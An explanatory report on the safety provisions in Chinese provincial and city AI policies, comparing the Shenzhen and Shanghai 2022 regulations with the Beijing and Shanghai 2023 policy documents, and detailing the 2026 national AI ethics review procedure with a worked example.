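# Safety provisions in the AI policies of China's provinces and cities

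## How local governments in China make AI rules

China's provinces and cities write their own policies on artificial intelligence (AI), in addition to the national rules. Local policymaking grew quickly after 2017, when the national government published a plan for China to become a global leader in AI by 2030. Local governments followed with their own strategies, research parks and subsidies, and competed to become national AI hubs (Singer and Sheehan, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, 2025). Since 2022, they have also issued binding regulations.

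Most of these documents aim to grow the AI industry. Many also include safety provisions, such as ethics review of research, testing of models, checks before release, labels on AI-generated content, early warning of risks, and cooperation with other countries. Concordia AI, an organisation that studies AI safety in China, reported in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that policies in the country's three biggest AI hubs aimed mainly to speed up development but also had provisions on ethics, testing and international cooperation.

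How much a safety provision matters depends first on the kind of document it is in. A company can be fined for ignoring a provision on safety testing in a local statute, but not for ignoring the same provision in an action plan.

### Levels of government and types of document

Mainland China has 31 provincial-level jurisdictions, which comprise the provinces, the autonomous regions, and four cities that the central government runs directly (Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing). The levels below them are ordinary cities, then counties and urban districts, then townships. Hong Kong and Macao have separate legal systems, so they do not belong in a comparison of mainland provinces.

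Each level of government has a people's congress, which is the legislature, and a people's government, which is the executive. China is a unitary state. Under the National People's Congress' *Organic Law of Local People's Congresses and Local People's Governments* (2022), every local government is accountable both to its own congress and to the government one level up, and all are subordinate to the State Council, China's cabinet. Article 5 allows local initiative under "the unified leadership of the central authorities".

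The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) divides the power to make law among state bodies and ranks the laws they make. For this reason, the website NPC Observer, in *NPC 2023* (2023), describes it as having "semi-constitutional status".

The strongest local instrument is the **local regulation** (地方性法规), a statute that a people's congress or its standing committee passes for its own territory. A provincial-level congress may legislate on local matters, including those that national law does not yet cover, as long as it does not contravene the constitution, national laws or State Council regulations. If a national law or State Council regulation later takes effect, any conflicting local provision becomes void, and the local congress must revise or repeal it. Only the national legislature may legislate on certain subjects, including crimes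 and their punishments and the basic civil system. A province could therefore require companies to test their AI models, but it could not create new AI crimes.

Ordinary cities have much less room to legislate. *More than 5,000 new regulations enacted at local level in 10 years* (China Daily, 2025) reports that 323 cities have legislative power. Their regulations may cover matters such as urban and rural development, ecological conservation, historic preservation and community-level governance, and an AI statute does not fit easily into that list. The province's standing committee must also approve each regulation.

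Shenzhen and Xiamen can get around this because both have special economic zones, areas that China set aside for market reforms and foreign investment. The National People's Congress, the national legislature, has authorised the congresses of such places to make **special economic zone regulations**. These can adapt national law within the limits of the authorisation, and the adapted version then prevails inside the zone. The Legislation Law also allows Shanghai to make special regulations for its Pudong New Area, and Hainan for its Free Trade Port.

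A provincial or city government can issue a **government rule** (规章), which is weaker than a local regulation passed by a congress. A government rule may not add to anyone's obligations or reduce anyone's rights without a basis in a law, a State Council regulation or a local regulation. If a government urgently needs a local regulation before the congress is ready, it may issue a rule first, but to keep the measures in force beyond two years it must ask the congress to legislate.

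Everything else is a **policy document**: opinions, notices, action plans, five-year plans and most texts with "measures" in their titles. Policy documents tell officials what to do and offer companies money, data or computing power. Opinions and notices from administrative agencies are not legally enforceable, as the legal scholar Jamie Horsley points out in DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022). They can still influence a company that wants a subsidy, because it must meet the attached conditions.

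Titles don't reliably distinguish government rules from policy documents, since "measures" (办法) may be either. The procedure is a more reliable guide. A government rule needs a decision by a full or executive meeting of the government, then an order signed by the governor or mayor.

The power to punish follows the same ranking. It comes from the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), which covers sanctions that officials impose without going through a criminal court.

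| Document | Who issues it | New duties for companies? | New penalties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local regulation | People's congress or its standing committee | Yes, if consistent with national law | Yes, except detention and loss of a business licence |
| Special economic zone regulation | Congress of a province or city with a zone | Yes, with some freedom to adapt national law | As for a local regulation, with the same freedom to adapt |
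| Government rule | Provincial or city government | Only with a basis in higher law | Warnings, public criticism and limited fines |
| Policy document | Government or one of its departments | No, though it can attach conditions to support | None |

There are further limits on local penalties. If national law already punishes an act, a local regulation can fill in the details but must stay within the national range of penalties. If a national law creates a duty but sets no penalty for breaching it, a local regulation that implements the law may add one, after hearings or similar consultation and with a written explanation to the body that made the law. The standing committee of the provincial congress caps the fines that government rules can impose.

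National laws and State Council regulations outrank local regulations, but most of China's national AI rules come from ministries and agencies, whose rules do not automatically override local regulations. If a ministry's rule conflicts with a local regulation and it is unclear which applies, the State Council takes up the question. It can decide in favor of the local regulation on its own, but if it prefers the ministry's rule, it must send the matter to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. On paper, this puts a provincial congress that legislates on AI in a fairly strong position against a ministry, though the Standing Committee can annul a local regulation that contravenes national law.

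### Dual leadership

Under Article 83 of the Organic Law, the provincial departments that carry out these rules are led by the provincial government and also receive "operational guidance or leadership" from the matching national ministry. This is usually called dual leadership (双重领导). For example, a provincial department of industry and information technology belongs to the provincial government but takes direction from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which leads on industrial policy and AI ethics review.

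The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of generative AI services, is both a state regulator and an office of the Communist Party's Central Committee, an arrangement officially described as "one institution having two nameplates" (DigiChina's translation). Its local offices have the same dual status. A provincial cyberspace office therefore answers to both the CAC and the provincial Party committee, whereas an ordinary department would answer to the provincial government instead of the committee. In Shaanxi province, for example, the office's director also sits on the province's Party Standing Committee, according to Lingua Sinica, a reference site on Chinese media.

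The best evidence on which superior has more influence over a local office comes from a district-level study. For *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?* (2024), Zhang, Xu and Liu spent three months inside the cyberspace office of an urban district in eastern China and interviewed 42 current and former staff. The higher-level cyberspace office supervised the district office only occasionally, by giving professional guidance. The district's Party committee, particularly its publicity department, controlled staffing, budgets, promotions and punishments. The district office had seven formal employees, who were supposed to monitor more than 60 social media platforms.

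The seven people in that one district worked on online censorship, not AI, and their number doesn't show how many staff Shanghai as a whole can deploy. But the provincial offices have the same two lines of command, and the CAC relies heavily on its local offices. Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, told Kuo (2023, *In a League of Its Own*) that the national CAC mainly sets rules and leaves the vast majority of enforcement to local offices, which vary in ability. Some of the most capable are in technology hubs such as Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. The CAC keeps the biggest cases for itself, including the one in which it fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan (about US$1.2 billion).

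A company in Hangzhou or Hefei will mostly deal with local officials over national AI rules. Those officials' budgets and careers may depend on local leaders who also want AI companies to grow.

### The national rules above the local ones

Four national texts matter most for what follows. The generative AI measures of 2023 require many generative AI services offered to the public to be officially registered, a step called filing, before launch. The ethics review measures of 2026 require organisations to set up committees to examine their AI projects. The labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require visible and hidden marks on AI-generated content. The Cybersecurity Law has included an article on AI since its amendments took effect on 1 January 2026. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes the general method as "small-incision" legislation,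 in which regulators write a separate rule for each technology or risk as it comes up.

Of the four, only the Cybersecurity Law is a statute of the national legislature. Under its new Article 20, the state supports basic AI research and key technologies such as algorithms, and advances infrastructure such as training data and computing power. The state also "improves AI ethical norms" and strengthens risk monitoring, risk assessment and supervision (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2026). Under the article's second paragraph, the state supports the use of AI to protect networks.

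Article 20 assigns actions only to "the state" and places no duties on companies. It does not divide the work between Beijing and the provinces, although Article 17 of the same law, on cybersecurity technology, expressly names provincial governments. Article 20's main effect is probably indirect. Ministry and local government rules need a basis in higher law before they can add obligations, and The Legal 500 interprets the article as a legislative basis for later AI rules.

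The amendment also raised fines for breaching cybersecurity duties. An AI company may well have such duties, but the fines do not enforce Article 20. According to the US Library of Congress's *China* (2026), the maximum fine for failing to protect a network rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan for operators of critical infrastructure, and from 100,000 to 2 million yuan for other operators. These maximums apply only when the consequences are grave or especially grave.

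China still has no comprehensive AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a news report of 4 November, confirmed this and quoted Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, who said the government would speed up work on one. Two days later the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress closed its session without passing an AI law. It adopted laws on corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, among others, and ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Provincial congresses can therefore still legislate on AI first, though a later national law could void part of what they write.

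### One word for safety and security

The safety clauses in these documents are hard to count because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. In English, Concordia AI uses "AI safety" to mean protecting people from harm that AI systems could cause, through accidents or misuse, and "AI security" to mean protecting the systems themselves from attack.

English-language sources translate *anquan* (安全) in Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law as either "security" or "safety". The article's first paragraph, quoted in Chinese in *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (金, 2026), calls for stronger *anquan jianguan* (安全监管). CSET translates this as "security supervision", while *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, uses "safety supervision". Xinhua's longer report on the same vote, *China approves amendment to cybersecurity law,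 highlighting safe AI development* (2025), uses both words in one sentence: "stronger security risk monitoring and enhanced AI safety regulations".

*Anquan* also covers control of speech. Creemers told Kuo that the Cybersecurity Law strengthened the CAC's hold on online content, and that the authorities had identified undesirable content as a key cybersecurity risk. So when a city promises to strengthen the *anquan* of large models (the usual Chinese policy term for big general-purpose systems such as language models), it might mean testing for dangerous abilities, protecting training data from theft, filtering forbidden political content, or all three.

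Because *anquan* can mean either safety or security, counting every clause that uses it would make local governments look far more concerned with accidents and misuse than they may be. Counting only the clauses that are clearly about safety would leave out real safety work described in vaguer terms. Some topics, such as the use of a model to carry out cyberattacks, involve both safety and security. Concordia AI writes "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear, but that does not settle how to count the clause. The action a clause requires, such as running a test, protecting a database or removing a post, is a better guide, but many clauses in local plans contain little more than the word *anquan*.

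## Which local policies contain which safety provisions

Because *anquan* is so vague, local policies are best compared by the action each clause calls for. The table below does this for four policies from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, a city in Guangdong province. All four cover ethics, safety testing and supervision before release. The Shanghai and Shenzhen texts contain nothing on alignment (making an AI model act on intended values) or on labels for AI-generated content.

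Only five of the 16 provisions in the table are duties. All five are in the two local statutes, and only one applies directly to AI companies.

| Provision | Shenzhen regulation (2022) | Shanghai regulation (2022) | Beijing measures on general-purpose AI (2023) | Shanghai measures on large models (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Duty | Duty | Support | Support |
| Safety or security testing | Support | Support | Support | Support |
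| Supervision before release | Duty | Duty | Support | Support |
| International cooperation | Support | Support | Unclear | Mention |
| Early warning of AI risks | Duty | Absent | Unclear | Absent |
| Alignment | Absent | Absent | Unclear | Absent |
| Labelling | Absent | Absent | Unclear | Absent |

The grades mean the following:

- **Mention:** the document names a goal or encourages others to pursue it.
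- **Support:** the government funds or organises work on it.
- **Duty:** someone has to carry out the measure itself.

If a document has several clauses on one subject, its grade is based on the strongest one. A clause that requires a city government to offer testing services counts as "support", because no company has to use them.

Four of Beijing's cells are unclear because the official English version (Beijing Municipal Government, 2023) appears to be condensed. It covers most of the 21 items in two or three sentences each. A subject missing from the English version may still be in the Chinese original.

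English versions can also make duties look more common than they are. In Article 16 of its regulation, Shanghai "encourages" (鼓励) companies to test their models. The Chinese text has no word for "shall" there, but the official translation, Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shanghai Municipality on Promoting the Development of the Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has "shall encourage". Nearly every item in the English version of Beijing's policy document begins with "Beijing shall", but a policy document can't create duties for companies.

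### Concordia AI's comparison

The seven categories come from Concordia AI, which compared the policies of six provincial-level jurisdictions in May 2024 for *The State of AI Safety in China*. Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Anhui had policies on general-purpose AI or large models, while Zhejiang and Fujian had broader policies on AI development. Concordia AI chose places that matter to the industry. It says the three economic regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong are home to more than 80% of China's AI innovation and development.

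Concordia AI made the comparison because China often tries out policies locally before adopting them nationally, so a safety clause in a provincial policy might be an early sign of a national rule. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk on Concordia AI's findings, Ng (2024) said that a senior official of the National People's Congress had recently suggested a preference for local trials and flexible use of existing rules over immediate national legislation. The local policies are therefore worth watching, though any particular clause may not spread.

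The comparison covered six policies, all from roughly the year before it, so it left out the Shenzhen and Shanghai regulations of 2022. Those two regulations contain all the duties in the table above. Comparing only the newer policies would therefore show what local governments were interested in but miss most of what they had made compulsory.

The newer policies cover some subjects missing from the Shanghai and Shenzhen texts. Concordia AI cited stronger risk foresight and the promotion of model alignment as examples from the six places. Shanghai's measures on large models include neither, so these clauses must come from Beijing, Guangdong, Zhejiang, Anhui or Fujian. Some local policy therefore addresses alignment, although three of the texts graded here do not.

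### The four documents

| Document | Issuer | Date | Legal type | End date | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen regulation | Standing committee of the city's congress | Passed 30 August 2022, in force 1 November 2022 | Special economic zone regulation | None | Develop the AI industry |
| Shanghai regulation | Standing committee of the city's congress | Passed 22 September 2022, in force 1 October 2022 | Local regulation | None | Build a world-class AI cluster |
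| Beijing measures | City government | 23 May 2023 | Policy document | None in the English version | Promote innovation in general-purpose AI |
| Shanghai measures | Five city bodies | 20 October 2023 | Policy document | Title covers 2023–2025 | Support the development and use of large models |

An official explanation in CSET's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022) describes the Shenzhen regulation as China's first legislation specifically for the AI industry. Fudan University describes Shanghai's regulation as the first at provincial level. Both claims can be true because Shenzhen is not a provincial-level city. Shenzhen passed its regulation about three weeks before Shanghai did, but Shanghai's took effect a month earlier.

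Beijing issued its measures on 23 May, according to China Justice Observer's *Beijing Promotes Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023), and announced them on 30 May at the close of a technology forum, according to China Daily's *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023). The Chinese term 通用人工智能 in their title can mean "general-purpose AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Beijing's English version uses the second, but the measures deal mostly with computing power, training data, large models and their uses in fields such as medicine and finance, rather than with human-level AI.

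Shanghai's economy and informatization commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会) issued the fourth document, *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023‑2025年）* (2023), jointly with the city's planning, science, finance and cyberspace authorities. One stated purpose is to implement the 2022 regulation. The measures have no separate expiry clause, but the period in their title ended in 2025.

Safety takes up a small part of each of the four policies. Shenzhen's chapter on governance has 10 of the regulation's 73 articles, and Shanghai's chapter on governance and security has 7 of 72. Beijing's policy has 21 items, 4 of which are about supervision. The explanation attached to the Shenzhen regulation describes its approach as "comprehensive promotion and reasonable and necessary regulation".

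### How one cell earns its grade

The table gives Shenzhen a "duty" for ethics because Article 72 of the regulation requires organisations and individuals that research or apply AI to carry out an ethics and safety review and a risk assessment ("应当……进行伦理安全规范审查和风险评估"). They must consider possible harm to national interests, public safety, commercial order and personal rights.

The most important word is 应当 ("shall" or "must"), the usual term for an obligation in Chinese statutes. Elsewhere, the regulation often uses the weaker terms 鼓励 ("encourage"), 支持 ("support") and 探索 ("explore"). Article 69 has both kinds of wording, requiring AI companies to include ethics risks in staff training but only encouraging them to use technical methods to prevent those risks.

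The Shenzhen cell gets the highest grade because the text is a special economic zone regulation and names who must act and what they must do. The same wording in a policy document would not be enough for that grade.

In the Chinese text, companies review the possible harms of their products and services under ethical and security norms. CSET's translation, "review ethical and security norms", is slightly misleading because it suggests that companies examine the norms themselves.

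Article 72 doesn't specify who should conduct the review, when it should happen or what would count as failing it. The article's penalty clause covers only the preceding paragraph, which lists banned acts such as discriminating against users. The duty to review is one paragraph earlier, so the clause doesn't cover it. Even for the banned acts, Shenzhen relies on penalties in existing laws, such as those on personal information and consumer protection.

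Shanghai's regulation sets no fines of its own either. Local legislators can add penalties to their statutes, but in these two cases they didn't.

### The other grades

**Ethics.** Shanghai is also rated "duty", but the duty falls on a public body. Article 66 sets up an expert committee on AI ethics and gives it the job of assessing risks in areas such as health and public safety. Article 67 gives companies a much vaguer obligation to "strengthen ethical awareness" (增强伦理意识), which the official English version translates more firmly as "observe ethical standards".

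The two 2023 policy documents offer services instead. Beijing promised a public platform and training on "principles and codes of conduct in scientific activities", which is probably a translation of the Chinese term for science and technology ethics. Shanghai planned a new testing centre for large models that would cover ethics, among other subjects.

**Testing.** All three cities offered to build testing facilities, support evaluation or organise work on standards. None of the four documents clearly requires a company to test a model. Shanghai's 2023 measures came closest to creating an incentive to test, by supporting state-owned companies and public institutions in preferring large models that had been tested and evaluated.

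Two clauses could be graded higher. Shenzhen's Article 72 requires a risk assessment, and Shanghai's Article 64 requires officials to carry out *anquan* inspections of AI applications. The table counts neither as a duty to test, because a company could assess risks on paper and an inspector could check an application without testing the model behind it. Counting both would raise the number of duties to test from five to seven.

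**Supervision before release.** The two regulations sort AI applications by risk. Shenzhen requires regulators to use advance assessment and risk warnings for high-risk applications. Shanghai lists high-risk products and services and requires a compliance review, though it doesn't specify that this must happen before release. For lower-risk applications, both cities combine advance disclosure with later checks. Both regulations left the detailed procedures to later measures by the city governments.

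The 2023 policy documents add no new checks. Beijing and Shanghai offered to guide companies through security assessment and algorithm filing, which national rules already required for some services. This counts as support because it helps companies meet an existing duty.

**Early warning.** Shenzhen is marked "duty" because Article 66 makes risk warnings part of how regulators supervise high-risk applications. Article 52 of Shanghai's regulation also mentions early warning, but it is about banks and other financial firms using AI to detect financial risks. Using AI to spot other dangers doesn't count as a warning system for AI itself.

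Most of the clauses on international cooperation have little to do with safety. Shenzhen supports foreign exchanges on research, technology and talent, and cooperation on standards. Shanghai's regulation goes further by offering a platform for international cooperation on AI governance and industry, and it allows public funds to support important exchanges. Shanghai's 2023 measures only encouraged Lingang, part of the city's free trade zone, to explore international cooperation on large models.

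**Alignment and labelling.** Both regulations contain phrases that could be mistaken for alignment or labelling provisions. They call for guidance on "social values" (社会价值观), but in passages about educating the public, not changing how models behave. They also ban unlawful uses of deep synthesis, the Chinese regulatory term for technology that generates or alters media, including deepfakes, but don't require anyone to label the results as AI-made.

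### Duties outside the seven categories

The seven categories leave out some of the firmest obligations in the regulations. Both Shenzhen and Shanghai prohibit AI products and services that endanger national security, violate privacy or discriminate against users. They also ban using algorithms for price discrimination or consumer fraud.

Article 71 of the Shenzhen regulation requires organisations to explain algorithms used for public decisions, or for business that affects the public interest, in a way the public can understand. Shanghai encourages but does not require a similar explanation of models that affect the public interest.

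Shanghai imposes its own duties on particular uses of AI. Companies that provide biometric identification, such as face recognition, must adopt technical safeguards and set up systems to manage their algorithms. Employers that use AI to help with hiring, promotion or discipline must follow ethical norms and may not set discriminatory conditions. Providers of AI-based public services must consider people who may struggle to use them, including older and disabled people, and offer alternatives where necessary.

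The same regulation also allows city departments to list minor violations that they will not punish, and to deal with them through criticism, guidance or meetings with the company instead. The departments may also explore sandboxes, which are arrangements for trying out new products under supervision.

Adding these clauses would raise the number of duties, especially for companies. The difference between the regulations and the 2023 policy documents would remain, because all the obligations are in the regulations.

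### Policies since mid-2024

According to Concordia AI's review of 2024, *AI Safety in China*, the most notable developments in China's AI governance that year were national guidance and voluntary standards. But local governments kept issuing policies, and by 2026 some were preparing legislation again.

| Place and document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing "AI+" action plan | July 2024 | Policy document for 2024–2025 |
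| Shanghai measures on AI applications | 28 July 2025 | Policy document |
| Beijing AI innovation hub action plan | 5 January 2026 | Policy document |
| Hainan "AI+" plan | Early 2026 | Policy document |
| Heilongjiang "AI+" plan | Early 2026 | Policy document |
| Chongqing AI plan | 31 July 2026 | Policy document for 2026–2030 |
| Xiamen AI regulation | July 2026 | Published as a draft |
| Hangzhou AI regulation | July 2026 | Published as a draft |
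| Jiangsu AI regulation | Planned | In preparation |

The government uses "AI+" to mean spreading AI through the rest of the economy. Beijing's 2024 plan builds on the city's general-purpose AI measures, according to its opening in CSET's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)* (2024). The city aimed to have three to five advanced foundation models, 100 excellent industry-specific models and 1,000 successful applications by the end of 2025, according to 王 (2026), a journalist at China City News. Beijing's January 2026 plan sets a larger target of bringing the city's core AI industry above 1 trillion yuan within two years.

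Shanghai did something similar in 2025. Its economy and informatization commission began its measures with 600 million yuan in vouchers for computing power, 300 million for using large models and 100 million for buying training data. A company could claim up to half the value of an eligible contract for using a large model, capped at 5 million yuan.

These figures show that both cities had moved from building large models towards getting businesses to use them. They don't show that safety had become less important, since the 2023 measures also began with industrial support and placed most of their supervision clauses near the end.

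The clearest change is in the type of document. Shenzhen and Shanghai passed statutes in 2022, and Beijing and Shanghai then relied on policy documents. By mid-2026 Xiamen, Hangzhou and Jiangsu were drafting statutes, which will not be binding unless adopted. Xiamen can draw on its special economic zone powers, while Hangzhou has only the narrower powers of an ordinary city. A Jiangsu regulation would apply across the whole province and, unlike the plans in Hainan, Heilongjiang and Chongqing, could create new duties.

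## Ethics review of AI research and development

In an ethics review, a committee weighs a project's possible harms against its benefits and decides whether the project can go ahead. Hospitals and universities have long reviewed research on people and animals this way. Shenzhen's 2022 regulation extended the duty to companies that research or apply AI but left out most of the procedure, which national ministries supplied in April 2026.

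### The committees in Shenzhen and Shanghai

The 2022 regulations also required each city to set up an ethics committee. In Shenzhen, Article 65 gives this job to the city government. In CSET's translation, the committee's main tasks are to:

- develop ethical and security norms for AI, and a system for managing them
- study how data and algorithms affect information rights, social ethics and employment
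- publish guidelines, white papers and collections of good company practice
- assess and supervise how AI companies in the city apply the norms

Under Article 66, Shanghai's committee is closer to an advisory panel. Besides assessing risks, it drafts guidelines, guides research on AI ethics and advises government departments. It encourages companies to set up their own ethics systems but has no power to supervise them.

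Neither committee approves or rejects individual projects. Shenzhen's committee could find that a company was ignoring the city's norms, but Article 65 gives it no power to penalize the company.

The two articles don't set the number of members, their terms or who appoints them. Shanghai was more specific about a separate committee on AI strategy. Under Article 7 of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress regulation, that committee's experts come from universities, research institutes, companies and other organisations.

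Shenzhen's ethics committee also depends on the city's industry bureau for its daily work. The same bureau drafts the city's AI industry plan, coordinates the industry's development and receives reports of ethics violations. Its officials would therefore have to help supervise the companies whose growth they are supposed to promote.

It is unclear whether either city set up its committee, or what the committees published if they did. Neither article contains a deadline.

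### National rules before 2026

The idea of ethics review for new technology predates the two cities' rules. In March 2022, five months before Shenzhen passed its regulation, the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued opinions on the ethics of science and technology. In its official explanation of the later AI rules, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), MIIT's science and technology department calls the opinions the "top-level design" (顶层设计) for this area.

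The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other national bodies added a review procedure in September 2023 with the trial measures for science and technology ethics review (*科技伦理审查办法（试行）*). The measures cover research that involves people, their personal data or laboratory animals. They also cover other work that may create ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development, and many AI projects fall under this second category.

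Article 4 of the 2023 measures requires organisations working in AI, medicine or the life sciences to set up an ethics committee if their research involves ethically sensitive fields. Other organisations may set one up if they need it.

Some provincial-level governments then wrote their own rules. In December 2024, Chongqing's science and technology bureau (2024), in *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引*, gave AI a separate category among the activities needing review. The category covers supplying and using AI as well as developing it, but the document is only administrative guidance. A college's compilation of ethics policies, *科技伦理相关政策汇编*, includes a Hunan document on ethics management for projects in the province's science and technology programme.

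### Who needs a committee under the 2026 measures

MIIT and nine other departments adopted the trial Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. They published the measures in early April, with immediate effect.

In *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, a report for the business news outlet Yicai, Zhu (2026) calls the measures the country's first dedicated rules of this kind. In *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, Yao (2026) quotes Wei Yiming, an industry and information technology expert, who describes them as an extension and refinement of the existing ethics system. Both descriptions fit, because the measures apply only to AI but rely on the 2023 measures for much of the detail, including how to form committees and expert panels.

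Article 9 makes universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies responsible for reviewing their own AI work and requires them to set up AI ethics committees in accordance with Article 4 of the 2023 measures. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, a commentary with an unofficial English translation, summarises the committee requirement as a duty on all organisations that develop AI. That is probably too broad, because Article 4 requires a committee only for research in ethically sensitive fields, so a company that uses AI to plan warehouse deliveries may well not need one.

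The duty to seek a review is similarly limited to AI work that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development, and to any other work for which national rules require a review.

The organisation has to provide staff, offices and money for its committee, and take steps to keep it independent. Members must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law.

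An organisation without a suitable committee can use an **ethics review and service centre**. Provincial authorities and national departments may set up these centres within existing organisations. The centres need full-time staff and can offer training and advice as well as reviews. Someone who works on AI without belonging to any organisation must use a centre.

### From application to decision

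The person in charge of the project applies to the committee or service centre with three sets of documents:

- a project plan, which covers the team, funding, algorithms, data sources, testing methods, expected products and intended users
- an assessment of the ethical risks, with plans for monitoring them, preventing harm and responding to emergencies
- a signed commitment to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity

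The committee then decides whether to accept the application and which route it should take.

| Route | When it applies | Who reviews the project | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Most projects | At least five committee members | 30 days, with extensions for complex cases |
| Simplified | Everyday levels of risk, small changes to an approved plan, or follow-up without major changes | At least two committee members | As above |
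| Emergency | Urgent situations such as public emergencies | Committee or service centre, under its own emergency procedure | Usually 72 hours |
| Expert re-examination | Work on a national list, after an initial review | Outside panel organised by a province or national department | A further 30 days |

A simplified review moves to the general route if either reviewer objects, has doubts or disagrees with the other. In an emergency involving work on the national list, the committee should usually finish the initial review within 36 hours. The 30-day limits are in calendar days and start when the reviewing body has accepted or received the application.

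Under Article 15, reviewers have to consider six subjects:

- human well-being, including whether the benefits justify the risks
- fairness, including bias in the training data or the design of the system
- whether the system is reliable and whether users can control it and intervene
- transparency about the system's purpose, workings and risks
- records that make it possible to trace problems and responsibility
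- privacy

Of the six criteria, control and reliability is the closest to AI safety in the narrow sense. It covers how a model performs in extreme situations and under interference, and whether the developer has plans for continuous monitoring and emergencies. None of the six specifically covers dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, though a committee could still consider these under the general balance of risks and benefits.

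The criteria also leave a lot to judgement. Reviewers must decide whether the choice of training data is "reasonable" and whether privacy protection is "sufficient", but the measures contain no numerical thresholds or required tests. In November 2026, Jiang Xiaojuan, a governance scholar at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, made a similar complaint about technology ethics more broadly, saying that the field had principles but lacked concrete yardsticks, which made the principles hard to apply (Science and Technology Daily, 2026, *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*).

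The committee can approve a project, reject it or require changes. Geopolitechs translates the last option as "approval after modification", but MIIT's explanation uses the phrase 修改后再审 ("review again after modification"), so making the changes doesn't guarantee approval.

An applicant who disagrees has three working days to appeal. The appeal goes back to the same committee or centre, which has seven working days to make a new decision if it finds the grounds sufficient.

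After approving a project, the committee must normally check it again at least once every 12 months, or every six months if the work is on the national list, and it can suspend or stop the work. Geopolitechs compares this continuing supervision to the regulation of medicines. The comparison fits the sequence of checks, but the developer's own committee is the main reviewer for most AI projects.

Organisations that work together on a project can recognise each other's reviews. In Article 46 of its 2022 regulation, Shenzhen had already encouraged hospitals to recognise each other's ethics reviews of medical device trials, partly to speed up trials of AI devices.

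#### Registration and penalties

Organisations must register their committees on a national ethics platform and submit annual reports on the committees' work. They must also register each project that is on the national list and report on how it is carried out. They do not have to register other projects, so officials may learn of those only through the annual reports or a complaint.

The measures contain no fines of their own. Article 32 refers violations to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress and other rules. A company that misused personal data in a project could face a penalty under the data laws. It is less clear what penalty, if any, a company would face for skipping its ethics review, because Article 32 doesn't specify which penalties apply to which violations.

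### What changed from the draft

MIIT published a draft for public comment in August 2025. The draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), already contained most of the procedure. The three types of work needing expert re-examination stayed almost the same in the final version, but several other provisions changed.

| Subject | August 2025 draft | April 2026 measures |
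|---|---|---|
| Organisations that must have a committee | Those "with the necessary prerequisites" | Those covered by Article 4 of the 2023 measures |
| Risks the applicant must assess | Intended use, misuse and abuse | Expected use |
| Monitoring and early warning in the application | Not mentioned | Required |
| Privacy as a separate criterion | No | Yes |
| One service centre both reviewing and re-examining a project | No ban | Banned |
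| Laws named as the basis for penalties | One | Four |
| Detailed local rules | Provinces "shall" write them | Provinces "may" write them |

The final rule on committees is probably stricter than the draft, under which a company could have argued that it lacked the means to run one. The sensitivity of the research now determines whether a company needs a committee, although it can still use a service centre if its committee isn't able to do the review.

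The change to the risk assessment matters more for safety, because a system that is harmless in its intended use can be dangerous if criminals misuse it. The draft expressly required applicants to consider both intended use and misuse. The final version, in Geopolitechs' translation, refers only to risks from the technology's expected application. An applicant could still discuss misuse under the broader heading of potential ethical risks, but a committee would have a weaker basis for insisting on it.

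Different translators produced the English versions of the draft and final texts, so small differences in wording may mean little. The ban on a centre acting twice and the separate privacy criterion are substantive additions.

### An example: a model that could sway public opinion

The national list covers three types of development:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions, life or health
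- models, applications and systems able to mobilise the public or influence social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health

Suppose a private company in Nanjing, the capital of Jiangsu province, wants to train a language model that writes persuasive posts about current affairs. The project leader applies to the company's own ethics committee. The plan explains where the training posts come from, how the model works, how the team will test it and who will use it. The risk assessment might cover false stories, manipulation, unfair treatment of social groups and how to shut the model down if something goes wrong.

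The committee accepts the application on 1 March. The risk is above the everyday level, so the committee can't use the simplified route. At least five members meet, who between them have expertise in AI, its uses, ethics and law. They can invite outside specialists to advise but not to vote.

The committee might find that the company can't trace which version of the model wrote a particular post. It could then require better records and review the project again. If everything goes smoothly, the committee finishes its initial review by 31 March.

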